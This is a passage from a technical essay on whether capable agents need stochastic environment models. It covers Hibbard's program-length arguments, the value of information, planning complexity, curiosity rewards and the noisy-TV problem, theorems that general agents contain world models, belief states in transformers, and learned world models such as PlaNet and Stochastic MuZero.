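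0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 ≈ 0.722

bits per flip. The stochastic program therefore gains about 0.278 bits on the table with each flip. If it starts out 50 bits longer, it will overtake the table after about 50 / 0.278 ≈ 180 flips. The exact point depends on luck, because an unusual run of tails would delay it, but it will usually be within about 40 flips of that figure. After 1,000 flips, the stochastic program will be ahead by about 228 bits, so its score will be about 2^228 times as high.

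A fair coin gives no such advantage. Each flip adds one bit to both description lengths, so the stochastic program can gain only from the few extra bits needed to record the table's length.

However, a deterministic program could compress the biased coin's flips instead of listing them in a table. One method, *arithmetic coding*, starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each head it keeps the lower 80% of the current interval, and for each tail the upper 20%. Each sequence of flips gets its own interval, whose width is the sequence's probability. One number from that interval is enough to recover all the flips, and storing it takes about 0.722 bits per flip. The program also needs decoding instructions and the total number of flips, but this overhead grows only about as fast as the logarithm of that total.

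A deterministic program with compressed data therefore fits the history almost as well as a stochastic one. Hutter's inequalities imply that for any computable stochastic model, there is a deterministic program for the history whose total description length is only slightly greater. A good fit from a stochastic program is thus weak evidence that the world is random.

The stochastic program forecasts heads on the next flip with probability 0.8, but a deterministic program reads the next flip from its stored number, so it predicts heads or tails with certainty. Many stored numbers fit the flips so far, and those that give heads next have four times the total weight of those that give tails. An agent that averages over all of them therefore also forecasts heads with probability 0.8. If it picks only one, its forecast is definite, and if it always predicts the likelier side, it will be wrong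 about a fifth of the time.

### When the chosen program approaches the true one

Hibbard then asks whether his agent will find the right program if the environment really is a finite stochastic loop program q. His Proposition 4.2 shows that only a limited number of rivals pose a serious threat:

1. Let q′ be a rival that is k bits longer than q. It beats q only on histories where P(h | q′) × 2^(−k) is greater than P(h | q).
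2. For any fixed sequence of actions, the values of P(h | q′) add up to 1 over all the possible histories. After multiplication by 2^(−k), they add up to 2^(−k).
3. The histories on which q′ wins therefore have a total probability of at most 2^(−k) under the true program.
4. The weights of all programs add up to no more than 1. For any small number ε, we can therefore set aside a finite set of programs so that the chance of *any* other program beating q is less than ε.

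For example, a rival program 20 bits longer than the true one has at most about a one in a million chance of beating it on a history of any given length.

The remaining rivals may be shorter than the true program, so the agent can't rule them out by length alone. By Proposition 4.3, the agent will eventually reject a rival if some measurable feature of the history has a different long-run average under the rival than under the true program, and the feature's variation around its average shrinks to zero under both.

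For the biased coin, this feature could be the fraction of heads. Suppose the rival program models a fair coin and has the same length as the true program. After 10,000 flips, the fraction should be close to 0.8 under the true program and 0.5 under the rival, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.005. The midpoint, 0.65, is at least 30 standard deviations from either average. Hibbard's proof uses a very cautious inequality, which allows at most 1/30² of each distribution to lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. The rival's chance of being chosen is still at most about 0.002, and it falls towards zero as the history grows.

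The agent can never rule out some alternatives to the true program, such as a shorter program that makes the same forecasts. Early events can also mislead the agent permanently. For example, an environment might toss a coin once and then show only 1s or only 0s forever. If the agent sees a long series of 1s, it will prefer the program "always 1" to the true program, because "always 1" is simpler and gives those observations twice the probability. The agent will predict all later observations correctly, but it will favour a model in which 0s were never possible.

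To exclude cases like this, Hibbard considers only environments that always eventually settle into the same group of states. Once there, the environment never leaves the group and can reach every state in it from every other. One example is a lamp that alternates between on and off. In such environments, the frequency of every short sequence of actions and observations converges to a fixed value. If the agent also considers only programs of this kind, any rival program that still has a chance of being chosen in the long run must match the true program on all these frequencies. Hibbard concludes that the chosen program will behave very similarly to the true one, even if it is a different program.

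These results rely on Hibbard's assumption that the agent chooses actions uniformly at random, which an agent pursuing a goal doesn't do. If its model wrongly predicts poor results from an action and it stops trying that action, it may never get the evidence that would correct the model, however long its history becomes.

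## Choosing actions with a stochastic model

An agent with a goal uses its environment model to compare possible actions. A deterministic model can make this comparison badly wrong, mainly because it gives the agent no reason to gather information before committing to an action.

### Maximum and average in turn

Hibbard gives each history h a utility u(h) between 0 and 1. The agent also cares about what comes later, so he defines the total value v of a history by two equations that refer to each other:

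v(h) = u(h) + γ max v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The maximum is over the agent's possible actions a, and the sum is over the possible observations o. The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. After history h, the agent takes the action a with the largest v(ha).

Hibbard compares this to a chess game in which the agent and the environment take turns. A chess program usually assumes that its opponent will make the most damaging reply, while this agent averages over the environment's possible replies using the probabilities from ρ.

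The result is a policy with one action for each history. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that an agent that doesn't know what its actions will do cannot rely on a fixed sequence of steps and should plan to react to what it observes. The equations allow for this because the agent takes a new maximum after each observation. With a fixed plan, it would have to choose all its actions first, then average once over the possible outcomes.

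With two actions and two observations, an agent that acts ten times has 2^10 = 1,024 fixed plans but 2^1023 policies. The recursion finds the best action after each history separately, working backwards from the last step, so it evaluates about 1.4 million histories instead of listing every policy.

If the model is deterministic, each sum has only one nonzero term, so the best policy is no better than the best fixed plan.

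### What a look is worth

Suppose the delivery robot can take a parcel the long way round, which always pays 6. It could also try a short cut through a door that is unlocked with probability 0.6. The short cut pays 10 if the door is unlocked and −10 if it is locked, because the robot then gets stuck in the passage. For a cost of 1, the robot can first drive to a spot where its camera shows whether the door is locked. (We can ignore discounting here. Rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 wouldn't change the robot's choice.)

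1. If the robot looks and the door is unlocked, its best action is the short cut, which pays 10.
2. If it looks and the door is locked, its best action is the long way, which pays 6.
3. Looking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 − 1 = 7.4.
4. Without looking, the short cut is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 and the long way is worth 6.

The robot should look. A planner that assumes the likeliest outcome would treat the door as certainly unlocked, and would value the same choices differently:

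| Choice | True average payoff | Payoff if the door were certainly unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| long way | 6 | 6 |
| short cut | 2 | 10 |
| look, then choose | 7.4 | 9 |

This planner takes the short cut and gets the worst average of the three. It would not look even if the penalty for looking were close to zero, because its model treats the camera's result as certain. A planner with the right probabilities but only fixed plans would do better, but could get at most 6. If it looked first and then ignored the result, it would get 5 by taking the long way and an average of 1 by taking the short cut.

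The look raises the robot's expected payoff from 6 to 8.4, before subtracting any payoff the robot loses by looking, so the robot should look if that loss is at most 2.4. Decision theorists call this increase of 2.4 the *value of information*. For an agent like this one, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it sees, and it is zero if nothing the agent might see would change its choice.

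The look loses its value quickly as the camera becomes less reliable. If the camera is right 85% of the time, the robot takes the short cut only after an "unlocked" reading, and looking first is worth 6.08 after its cost, barely more than the 6 from taking the long way. If the camera is right less than about 73% of the time, the short cut is worth less than 6 even after an "unlocked" reading. The robot would then take the long way whatever the camera showed, so the look would be worthless even if it had no cost.

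Now suppose the door is always unlocked, but the robot's wheels slip on a ramp in the passage on 40% of attempts, with the same payoffs. The robot's forecast for the short cut is the same as before. But no camera can show in advance whether the wheels will slip, so looking has no value and the robot should take the long way. The recursion gives the right action in both cases without a special rule for reducible uncertainty, because ρ includes forecasts of what will happen after each possible look.

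### When a deterministic plan is good enough

In one important class of problems, an agent loses nothing by planning as if there were no chance. Suppose the robot is x metres from its charger and moves by a, but a random error w puts it at x + a + w. The error has mean 0 and variance σ². The robot's penalty is the square of its final distance plus the square of its movement, which averages

(x + a)² + a² + σ²

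The error adds σ² whatever the robot does, so the best movement is −x/2, exactly as it would be without the error.

Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence*. It also holds over many steps if the state changes linearly, the penalties are quadratic and the noise doesn't depend on the actions. The lowest expected future penalty then has the form Px² + c, where P and c are constants at each step, and averaging over the error only adds another constant, Pσ². If the robot's sensors are noisy too, it can plan as if it were at the average position in its belief state, as long as its movements don't affect how uncertain it will be. The planning is then deterministic, but the robot still needs a stochastic model to calculate that average.

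The equivalence no longer holds if the error grows with the movement. If the error's variance is a², for example, the best movement shrinks to −x/3, so from three metres away the robot should move one metre instead of one and a half. The equivalence would also fail if there were a staircase just behind the charger, because overshooting would be much worse than stopping short.

Doors and locks don't fit these equations, but an agent can sometimes manage without probabilities by replanning. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that turns a probabilistic problem into a deterministic one and solves it with FF, an ordinary planner. The program follows the plan until something unexpected happens, then makes a new plan from there. It won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition and, though not an official entry, also did best on the 2006 competition's problems.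 Yoon and colleagues call this success quite surprising for such a simple approach.

Replanning works when the robot's wheels slip on one push in five. The robot plans to push the door, and if the push fails, it makes the same plan again. It needs 1.25 pushes on average, and knowing the probability of a slip wouldn't reduce this number.

Replanning fails when a surprise leaves the agent with no way to reach its goal. Suppose a robot can take a route with three passages, each with a 20% chance of trapping it permanently, or a longer route with six safe passages. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome of each action picks the shorter route, and the robot reaches its goal only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time. FF-Replan's victory is therefore better evidence that the competition's problems usually let agents recover from surprises than that planners can generally ignore probabilities.

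### The computational price

The recursion's tree of possible histories grows very quickly. If γ is 0.9, everything from 66 steps ahead onwards can add at most 0.01 to a history's value, so the agent could safely ignore it. But with two actions and two observations, there are 4^66, or about 5 × 10^39, histories of 66 steps.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid most of this tree, and one does if the agent can always see the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that the best policy can then take only polynomial time to compute. (The time is polynomial in the size of the problem's description, so it may still be far too long for a building with 100 locks, which has 2^100 states.)

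Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is *PSPACE-complete* with partial observability and a finite number of steps. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in PSPACE, including those in NP. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist, though nobody has proved that it can't. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that even after unlimited precomputation, an agent most likely couldn't carry out the best policy efficiently.

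The problem is easier if the agent observes nothing. It is then only NP-complete, because the agent needs just a fixed plan, which is short and easy to evaluate. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from reacting to observations. One compromise is to consider only policies with short descriptions. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best of these is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP lies between NP and PSPACE, so the problem is probably easier than finding the best policy of any size, but still hard.

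*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that if the process can go on for ever, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan has more than a given chance of success. It proves similar results for discounted rewards. Hibbard's agent can still calculate the value of its best policy to within any margin, such as 0.01, because the discount lets it cut off the tree. But it can't always decide whether that value is above an exact threshold.

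These are worst-case results, and practical agents use approximations. One common method is to sample from the model instead of summing over every observation. For example, averaging 100 simulated attempts at the short cut would estimate its value with a standard error of about 1, which is small enough to distinguish a value of 2 from one of 6. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which Veness and colleagues used to approximate AIXI, concentrates samples on the actions that look most promising. When the model is a known POMDP, many solvers calculate values only for belief states that the agent is likely to reach.

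Agents that learn their model with a neural network often do most of their planning before they act. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of this approach. The agent trains its policy on imagined sequences of about 15 steps, and a second network learns to estimate the value of the states the agent reaches. The agent can then act on the trained policy without searching a tree.

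### The noisy television

An agent that samples or imagines only a few steps ahead may never discover that gathering information is worthwhile, because the benefit may come much later. Designers therefore often add an *intrinsic reward* for exploring, which the agent receives whether or not it achieves anything else.

An agent rewarded for surprise will prefer a television showing random black and white dots to a door it can learn about. The surprise of an observation to which the agent gave probability p is −log2 p bits. The first look at the door that is unlocked with probability 0.6 gives 0.97 bits on average, and later looks give nothing, because the lock doesn't change. The television gives one bit per dot at every step for ever, even to an agent with a perfect model of it. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this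 problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards in 1991.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent had to find a goal at the far end of a simulated maze with nine rooms. When it was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it failed in every trial. When it was also rewarded for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough.

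Burda and colleagues add that partial observability, a poor learning algorithm or too simple a model can cause the same problem even in a deterministic environment. A television that showed the output of a good pseudorandom generator would attract the agent just as much.

The fault is in the reward itself, so better learning alone won't fix it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this with a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display permanently off. If it doesn't inspect the machine, it can play with the display, which shows random colours and digits that the agent controls. The agent already knows the display's rule, so it would learn nothing by playing.

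With the beliefs that Viteri and colleagues assume, the startup observation carries two bits of surprise either way. After that, the display provides another bit each time it shows a colour, but none if it is switched off. They prove that any policy maximising discounted surprise skips the inspection, whatever the discount. Skipping it has a lasting disadvantage, because the agent cannot conclude from any finite period of silence that the alarm will never ring.

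*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the mistake in terms of the value of information. Watching the television adds no such value, but it produces the highest prediction error in the environment, and that error never falls. Rewarding novelty instead of error only partly solves the problem. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar images will eventually stop watching a television that shuffles a few pictures, but it could watch forever if the pictures were always new.

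### Rewarding what the agent can still learn

Most remedies try to reward only the part of the error that learning can remove. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, do this with a second network, the critic:

1. The agent's model predicts the next observation, and the agent measures the error.
2. The model trains on the observation, and the agent measures the error that remains.
3. The critic learns to predict this remaining error for each situation.
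4. The agent's reward is its original error minus the critic's prediction.

For random noise, the two errors soon become about equal and the reward falls to roughly zero. The critic can learn this early because it only has to predict the size of the error, which is easier than predicting the observation.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 900 cells. In the learnable half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 binary pixels. In the other half, every visit produces a new random pattern. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

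| What the agent receives a reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| reduction in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| error minus the critic's prediction | 1.86 |
| error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 0.5 × √200, or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for raw error therefore ended up with a model no better than this on the half it could have learned. The critic's advantage over random movement is much smaller, partly because an agent moving at random can easily cross an open grid. Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tested their method in more complex environments.

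*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tests a similar reward, for improvements in the model's predictions, on harder tasks. In one, a car has to explore a valley, and an extra action freezes the car and produces random readings. Adding this action reduced the share of the valley's states that the paper's agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%, a relative drop of 12.4%. Six rival methods had relative drops of between 33% and 86%, but four of them covered more than 76.5% without noise. The best rival reached 61.0% with noise, and the 6-point gap between it and the paper's agent is small compared with the variation between the five runs.

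That rival uses an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately, and rewards the agent for going where their predictions disagree. On pure noise, the models learn to predict the same average, so the disagreement fades. Joseph and colleagues also use an ensemble, but subtract the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same imagined sequence would resolve. On three maze tasks with a noisy television, both their method and an older ensemble method kept succeeding, while the success rates of the methods without ensembles fell to almost zero.

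*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which applies this research to agents built on language models, describes a general trend from rewarding surprise to rewarding growing understanding. But an agent can understand only what its model can learn. Bhaskara and Wang point out that their critic also treats any pattern the model is too limited to learn as noise. This saves effort, but the agent may stop exploring something a larger model could have predicted.

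These rewards also don't depend on whether the knowledge is useful. An agent rewarded for learning will study a complicated wallpaper pattern for as long as its predictions improve, even if the pattern is irrelevant to its tasks. Looking at the lock was worth 2.4 only because it could change the robot's route.

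## Whether a capable agent must contain such a model

Some agents act well without calculating ρ. These *model-free* agents directly learn either the value of each action or a rule that maps their history to an action. If they can be as capable as agents that predict their observations, Hibbard's conclusion applies to only one way of building an agent.

### Acting without forecasts

Hibbard himself raises the objection that a capable agent may not need such a model, and gives two examples. A DeepMind system learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen and the score, and surpassed the best human players at three of them. It learned to estimate v(ha), the value of taking action a after history h, and picked the action with the highest estimate, without predicting the next screen. Hayek, a program by Eric Baum and Igor Durdanovic, learned to solve a block-stacking puzzle with about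 1,000 small agents that paid each other for work. Agents that contributed nothing went bankrupt, and the rest together formed a rule for choosing moves.

Hibbard replies that the functions these systems learned "must implicitly encode knowledge of the environment", since the systems couldn't otherwise earn high rewards. He doesn't say how much knowledge this takes, or whether it includes probabilities. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent that keeps interacting with its surroundings therefore doesn't need to represent them.

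Suppose the delivery robot must choose between the short cut, worth 10 if the door is unlocked and −10 if it is locked, and the long way, worth 6, without checking the door first. If the door is unlocked with probability p, the short cut has an expected value of 20p − 10. If a model-free rule rightly sends the robot the long way, we can infer only that p is at most 0.8, and the same rule would work just as well if p were 0.1.

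But suppose the robot chooses well whatever the long way is worth, taking the short cut whenever the long way is worth less than 2 and the long way whenever it is worth more. Then the short cut's expected value, 20p − 10, must equal 2, so p is 0.6. Good choices across a range of tasks can therefore determine a probability exactly, even though a single good choice may encode very little about the environment.

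### Paired goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem based on a similar idea. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, with fixed probabilities for moving between them. It also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. A *general* agent accepts any goal up to some depth n. It is *near-optimal* if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 54% of the time where a perfect agent would succeed 60%. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent plans, has beliefs or maximises utility.

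Take the building where the robot's wheels slip, and suppose the door closes again after each push. An observer who doesn't know that pushes work with probability 0.8 gives the robot a choice of two tasks:

- flash a green light, then have at most k of the next 10 pushes open the door
- flash a red light, then have more than k of them open it

The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so it should choose the more likely alternative. When k is 7, green has a 0.32 chance and red has 0.68. When k is 8, green has 0.62 and red has 0.38. An optimal robot therefore flashes red for every k up to 7 and green from 8 onwards. From this switch, the observer can infer that the median number of successes is 8, which puts the probability of a successful push between about 0.74 and 0.84. The observer can estimate the probability of every other transition in the same way, without examining the robot's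 program.

A near-optimal robot may switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.45, it could still flash red when k is 8, because red's chance is about 60% of green's. Richens and colleagues limit the resulting error as follows:

1. Let P be the true probability, N the number of attempts and k* the value of k at which the agent switches to "at most k". At the previous value it still chose "more than k* − 1", which means at least k* successes. That outcome must therefore have at least 1 − δ times the probability of fewer than k* successes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of at least k* successes is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).
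2. The number of successes has mean NP and variance NP(1 − P). By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a value t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). So k* can't be more than 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations above the mean, and a similar argument applies below it.
3. Estimating P as k*/N therefore gives an error of at most √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))).
4. The goal has depth n = 2N + 1, with one sub-goal for the light and two for each attempt, namely making the push and getting the result. Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound

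√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. This corresponds to 50 attempts. The bound is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 901, so even an unreliable agent must encode accurate probabilities if it meets the standard for deep enough goals.

The agent can still ignore rare events. With the same n and δ, a P of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.0047, almost five times P.

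Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a model if its goals look only one step ahead. A robot that wants the door open at the next step should push if pushing is its best chance, whether that chance is 0.8 or 0.2. Its choices can show which action is best, but they put no useful limit on any single probability. (The short cut is different because the observer can vary a known payoff, whereas these goals only succeed or fail.)

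Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. Good average performance may be enough to recover a model, although the environment was very small.

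People sometimes cite an older result, the *good regulator theorem* of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, for a similar conclusion. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent minimising its environment's entropy must act deterministically. Such an agent could take the same action in every state, which would hardly count as having a model.

### Random choices and hidden states

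*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions: that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the whole state.

The choices of an agent that acts at random may not reveal what it knows. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between red and green for every k, it always succeeds with probability 1/2. This is at least half the best possible chance, so the agent meets the standard for δ = 0.5 even though its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and finds the value of k at which the agent's more probable choice changes. For P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, his bound on the error is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

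He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most 7 of 10 pushes" covers 968 sequences of successes and failures. An observer could instead offer the robot a choice between r successes in a row and a single failure. If pushes work with probability 0.8, seven successes in a row have probability 0.21, one failure has 0.20, and eight successes have 0.17. An optimal robot would therefore choose seven successes over one failure, but one failure over eight successes. From these two choices, the observer can infer that a push works with probability between about 0.797 and 0.812, a much narrower range than the one from ten pushes.

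The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. Suppose the robot's camera is broken and always shows a grey screen. The robot can still achieve the paired goals by moving and pushing at random, because with no time limit it will eventually push the door ten times. It will never find out whether it succeeded. But it has to flash the right light at the start, so it must still encode the probability that a push opens the door.

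Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and says it depends on stating the goals in terms of the environment's true states. The robot could never have learned the probability from a grey screen, so it would have needed either a designer to build it in or luck. The theorem establishes what an agent must encode to meet the standard, but not that an agent can learn to meet it.

If the goals were about observations instead, the robot wouldn't need to know anything about the door, because it would achieve "see a grey screen" and fail "see an open door" whatever it did. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover from agents with goals like these. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make his own result false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

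This caveat matters for Hibbard's argument because his basic framework defines utility on interaction histories, not on hidden states. An agent could achieve high utility without distinguishing hidden states that do not affect its forecasts. Hibbard later proposes utility functions based on the agent's environment model, but an agent with such a utility function already has a model.

### What the theorems leave open

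The model recovered using the theorems is stochastic only where the environment is. If a transition probability P is 0 or 1, Richens and colleagues' error bound is zero, so the estimate is exact. In a fully observed deterministic world, the recovered model would therefore be deterministic, and an agent could be perfectly general without representing any probabilities.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the estimate can be 0 even when the event has a small chance of happening. An event with probability 0.001 has about a 95% chance of never happening in 50 attempts. A near-optimal agent with δ = 0.1 would choose "at most 0", and the procedure would estimate the probability as 0.

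Neither theorem covers the building with locked doors, because a robot without a key can't unlock a door and so can't get from every state to every other. Even where hidden states are allowed, the observer recovers the probability of a transition from a known state, not the agent's belief about which state it is in. So the theorems support the claim that general agents must encode the probabilities in their environment, but they don't address the part of Hibbard's argument that relies on the agent's partial view.

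It is also unclear how much follows from an agent "containing" a model. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The paired goals are close to questions about probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that does well on them must encode the answers. An agent that only delivers parcels, or only plays one Atari game, may never face such goals. Hibbard is probably right to reply that these agents encode some knowledge of their environments, but that knowledge could be as slight as "p is at most 0.8".

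### Belief states inside transformers

An agent that sees only part of its environment can use a belief state to forecast. Researchers have looked for belief states inside *transformers*, the neural networks behind most language models. These networks learn to predict the next *token*, such as a word or letter.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, which are like POMDPs without actions. They knew the process behind each sequence, so they could calculate the correct belief state after every token. They used linear regression to test whether a weighted sum of the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, could reproduce those beliefs.

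One process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle whose corners represented certainty. The possible beliefs formed a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a close copy of this fractal in the network's 64 final-layer activations. When they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and sequences, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not just a product of the fitting method.

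Another process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second bit is a fair coin flip whatever the first was, but the network has to store the first bit to predict the third. After seeing the first bit, a network could therefore forecast the second perfectly without its final layer distinguishing 0 from 1, as long as it stored the first bit elsewhere.

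Shai and colleagues found the belief states for this process only by combining activations from all the layers. They used the distances between the correct beliefs to predict the distances between the network's representations, and got an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect prediction. When they used the distances between next-token forecasts instead, R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that its next forecast didn't need.

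These experiments used processes with at most five hidden states and three tokens, and didn't test whether the networks used the beliefs to make predictions. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. An optimal predictor must distinguish histories that lead to different futures, but it doesn't have to do so in a form that linear regression can find.

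A later paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), proposes a mechanism. It interprets *attention*, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, as moving information within the space of possible beliefs.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models that they had not trained on hidden Markov models. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. They fitted a linear formula to 1,000 positions near the end of each sequence and tested it on 4,000 others. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled or random beliefs gave extremely low values.

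The models' actual predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. In most cases, Balcells and colleagues got better predictions from a model's activations than from its final output, which suggests that the models don't use all the information they hold.

They also found evidence that the models use some of this information. Targeted changes to the part of the activations that carried the belief left predictions about as accurate as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much less accurate. The earlier experiments showed only that the information was present.

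Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, so their results don't show how common belief states are. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, often did no better than a predictor that uses only the latest letter. Formulas fitted to one process also decoded beliefs about related processes better than they should have, so some of the decoded information was not specific to the process that produced the letters.

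None of these networks had to choose actions in the experiments. Their training also rewarded accurate probabilities, because language models are usually trained using the logarithmic score of their next-token forecasts as the penalty. An agent that learns only from rewards, such as the Atari player, is not scored on its forecasts, so it might not develop belief states even if these networks do.

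## Deterministic and stochastic learned models compared

A *learned world model* is an environment model held in a trained neural network. Researchers build both deterministic and stochastic versions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that deterministic models predict a single next observation and typically learn by regression, while stochastic models can represent several possible outcomes. Regression usually uses squared error as its penalty, which causes problems whenever more than one outcome is possible.

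### The average of two futures

Suppose a ball rolls towards a wedge that sends it one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability. Nothing in the camera image shows which way it will go. A network that must predict the ball's position with a single number f has an average squared error of

½(f + 1)² + ½(f − 1)² = f² + 1

This is smallest when f is 0, a point directly behind the wedge where the ball never goes. In general, the output with the lowest squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. More data won't help, because it only brings the network's output closer to that average.

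If the network predicts an image rather than a position, it averages each pixel separately and draws two half-bright balls. If training penalises the absolute error instead, the best output for each pixel is its median. When the ball is equally likely to land in any of three places, every pixel is dark at least two-thirds of the time, so the predicted image contains no ball.

These errors can reverse a robot's decision. Suppose the robot wants to avoid the ball and can wait on the left, on the right or behind the wedge. Each side has a 0.5 chance of a collision, and the place behind the wedge is safe. A forecast of 0 makes the sides look safe and the place behind the wedge look dangerous, so the robot avoids the only safe place. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot may pass an obstacle on either side but the average of the two routes goes through the obstacle.

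Squared error also makes the fault hard to notice in tests. A model that picks left or right at random always predicts a possible outcome, but its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The model that always predicts the impossible position has a lower average error, 1.

### Predicting a distribution

A network can avoid the averaging problem by outputting the parameters of a probability distribution. The simplest choice is a Gaussian (a bell curve), for which the network outputs a mean and a variance, as Huang's earlier model *VJEPA* (2026) does. For the ball, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It correctly shows that the position is uncertain, but its density behind the wedge is still about 1.65 times its density at the two places where the ball can land.

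Huang therefore uses a *mixture density network*, an older design that outputs several Gaussians with a weight for each. One can be centered at −1 and another at +1, with little probability in between. For predictions over several steps, the network chooses one member of the mixture for the whole sequence. If it chose again at each of five steps, the ball would stay on one side in only 1 of 16 predicted sequences. Huang reports that, in controlled experiments with more than one possible future, planning with the complete mixture led to substantially better decisions than planning with its mean.

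Huang also points out that minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian of fixed width by the logarithmic score. Training a deterministic model this way therefore allows for random error, but always of the same size and shape, and the model's forecasts don't include it.

### PlaNet and Stochastic MuZero

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) reports an early comparison of deterministic and stochastic models. Its agent, PlaNet, learned to control simulated bodies from camera images. PlaNet planned in a *latent space*, predicting a compact list of numbers, the latent state, instead of the next image. The deterministic part of this state was a memory of 200 numbers, and the stochastic part was 30 numbers drawn from Gaussians.

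Hafner and colleagues also trained one version with only the deterministic part and another with only the stochastic part. On six control tasks, both parts helped, but the stochastic part mattered more, and without it the agent did not learn. Although the simulated physics was deterministic, they suggested the tasks were stochastic from the agent's perspective because it couldn't fully observe the starting state. Another possible explanation was that the randomness gave the agent's plans a safety margin, in which case the result would be weaker evidence about prediction.

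MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, used a deterministic latent model. The model predicted rewards, values and promising moves, so it did not need to reconstruct the next board. But a planner with a deterministic model cannot prepare different replies to different chance events. In the puzzle game 2048, a new tile appears on a random empty square after every move, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. If a move leaves six empty squares, the new tile can produce 12 different boards, and the best next move may differ between them.

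*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which first predicts the effect of a move, then assigns probabilities to a set of chance events, and then predicts the state that follows each event. It matched or exceeded the best previous programs at 2048 and backgammon, while ordinary MuZero did much worse at both. It also played Go, a game without chance, as well as MuZero did.

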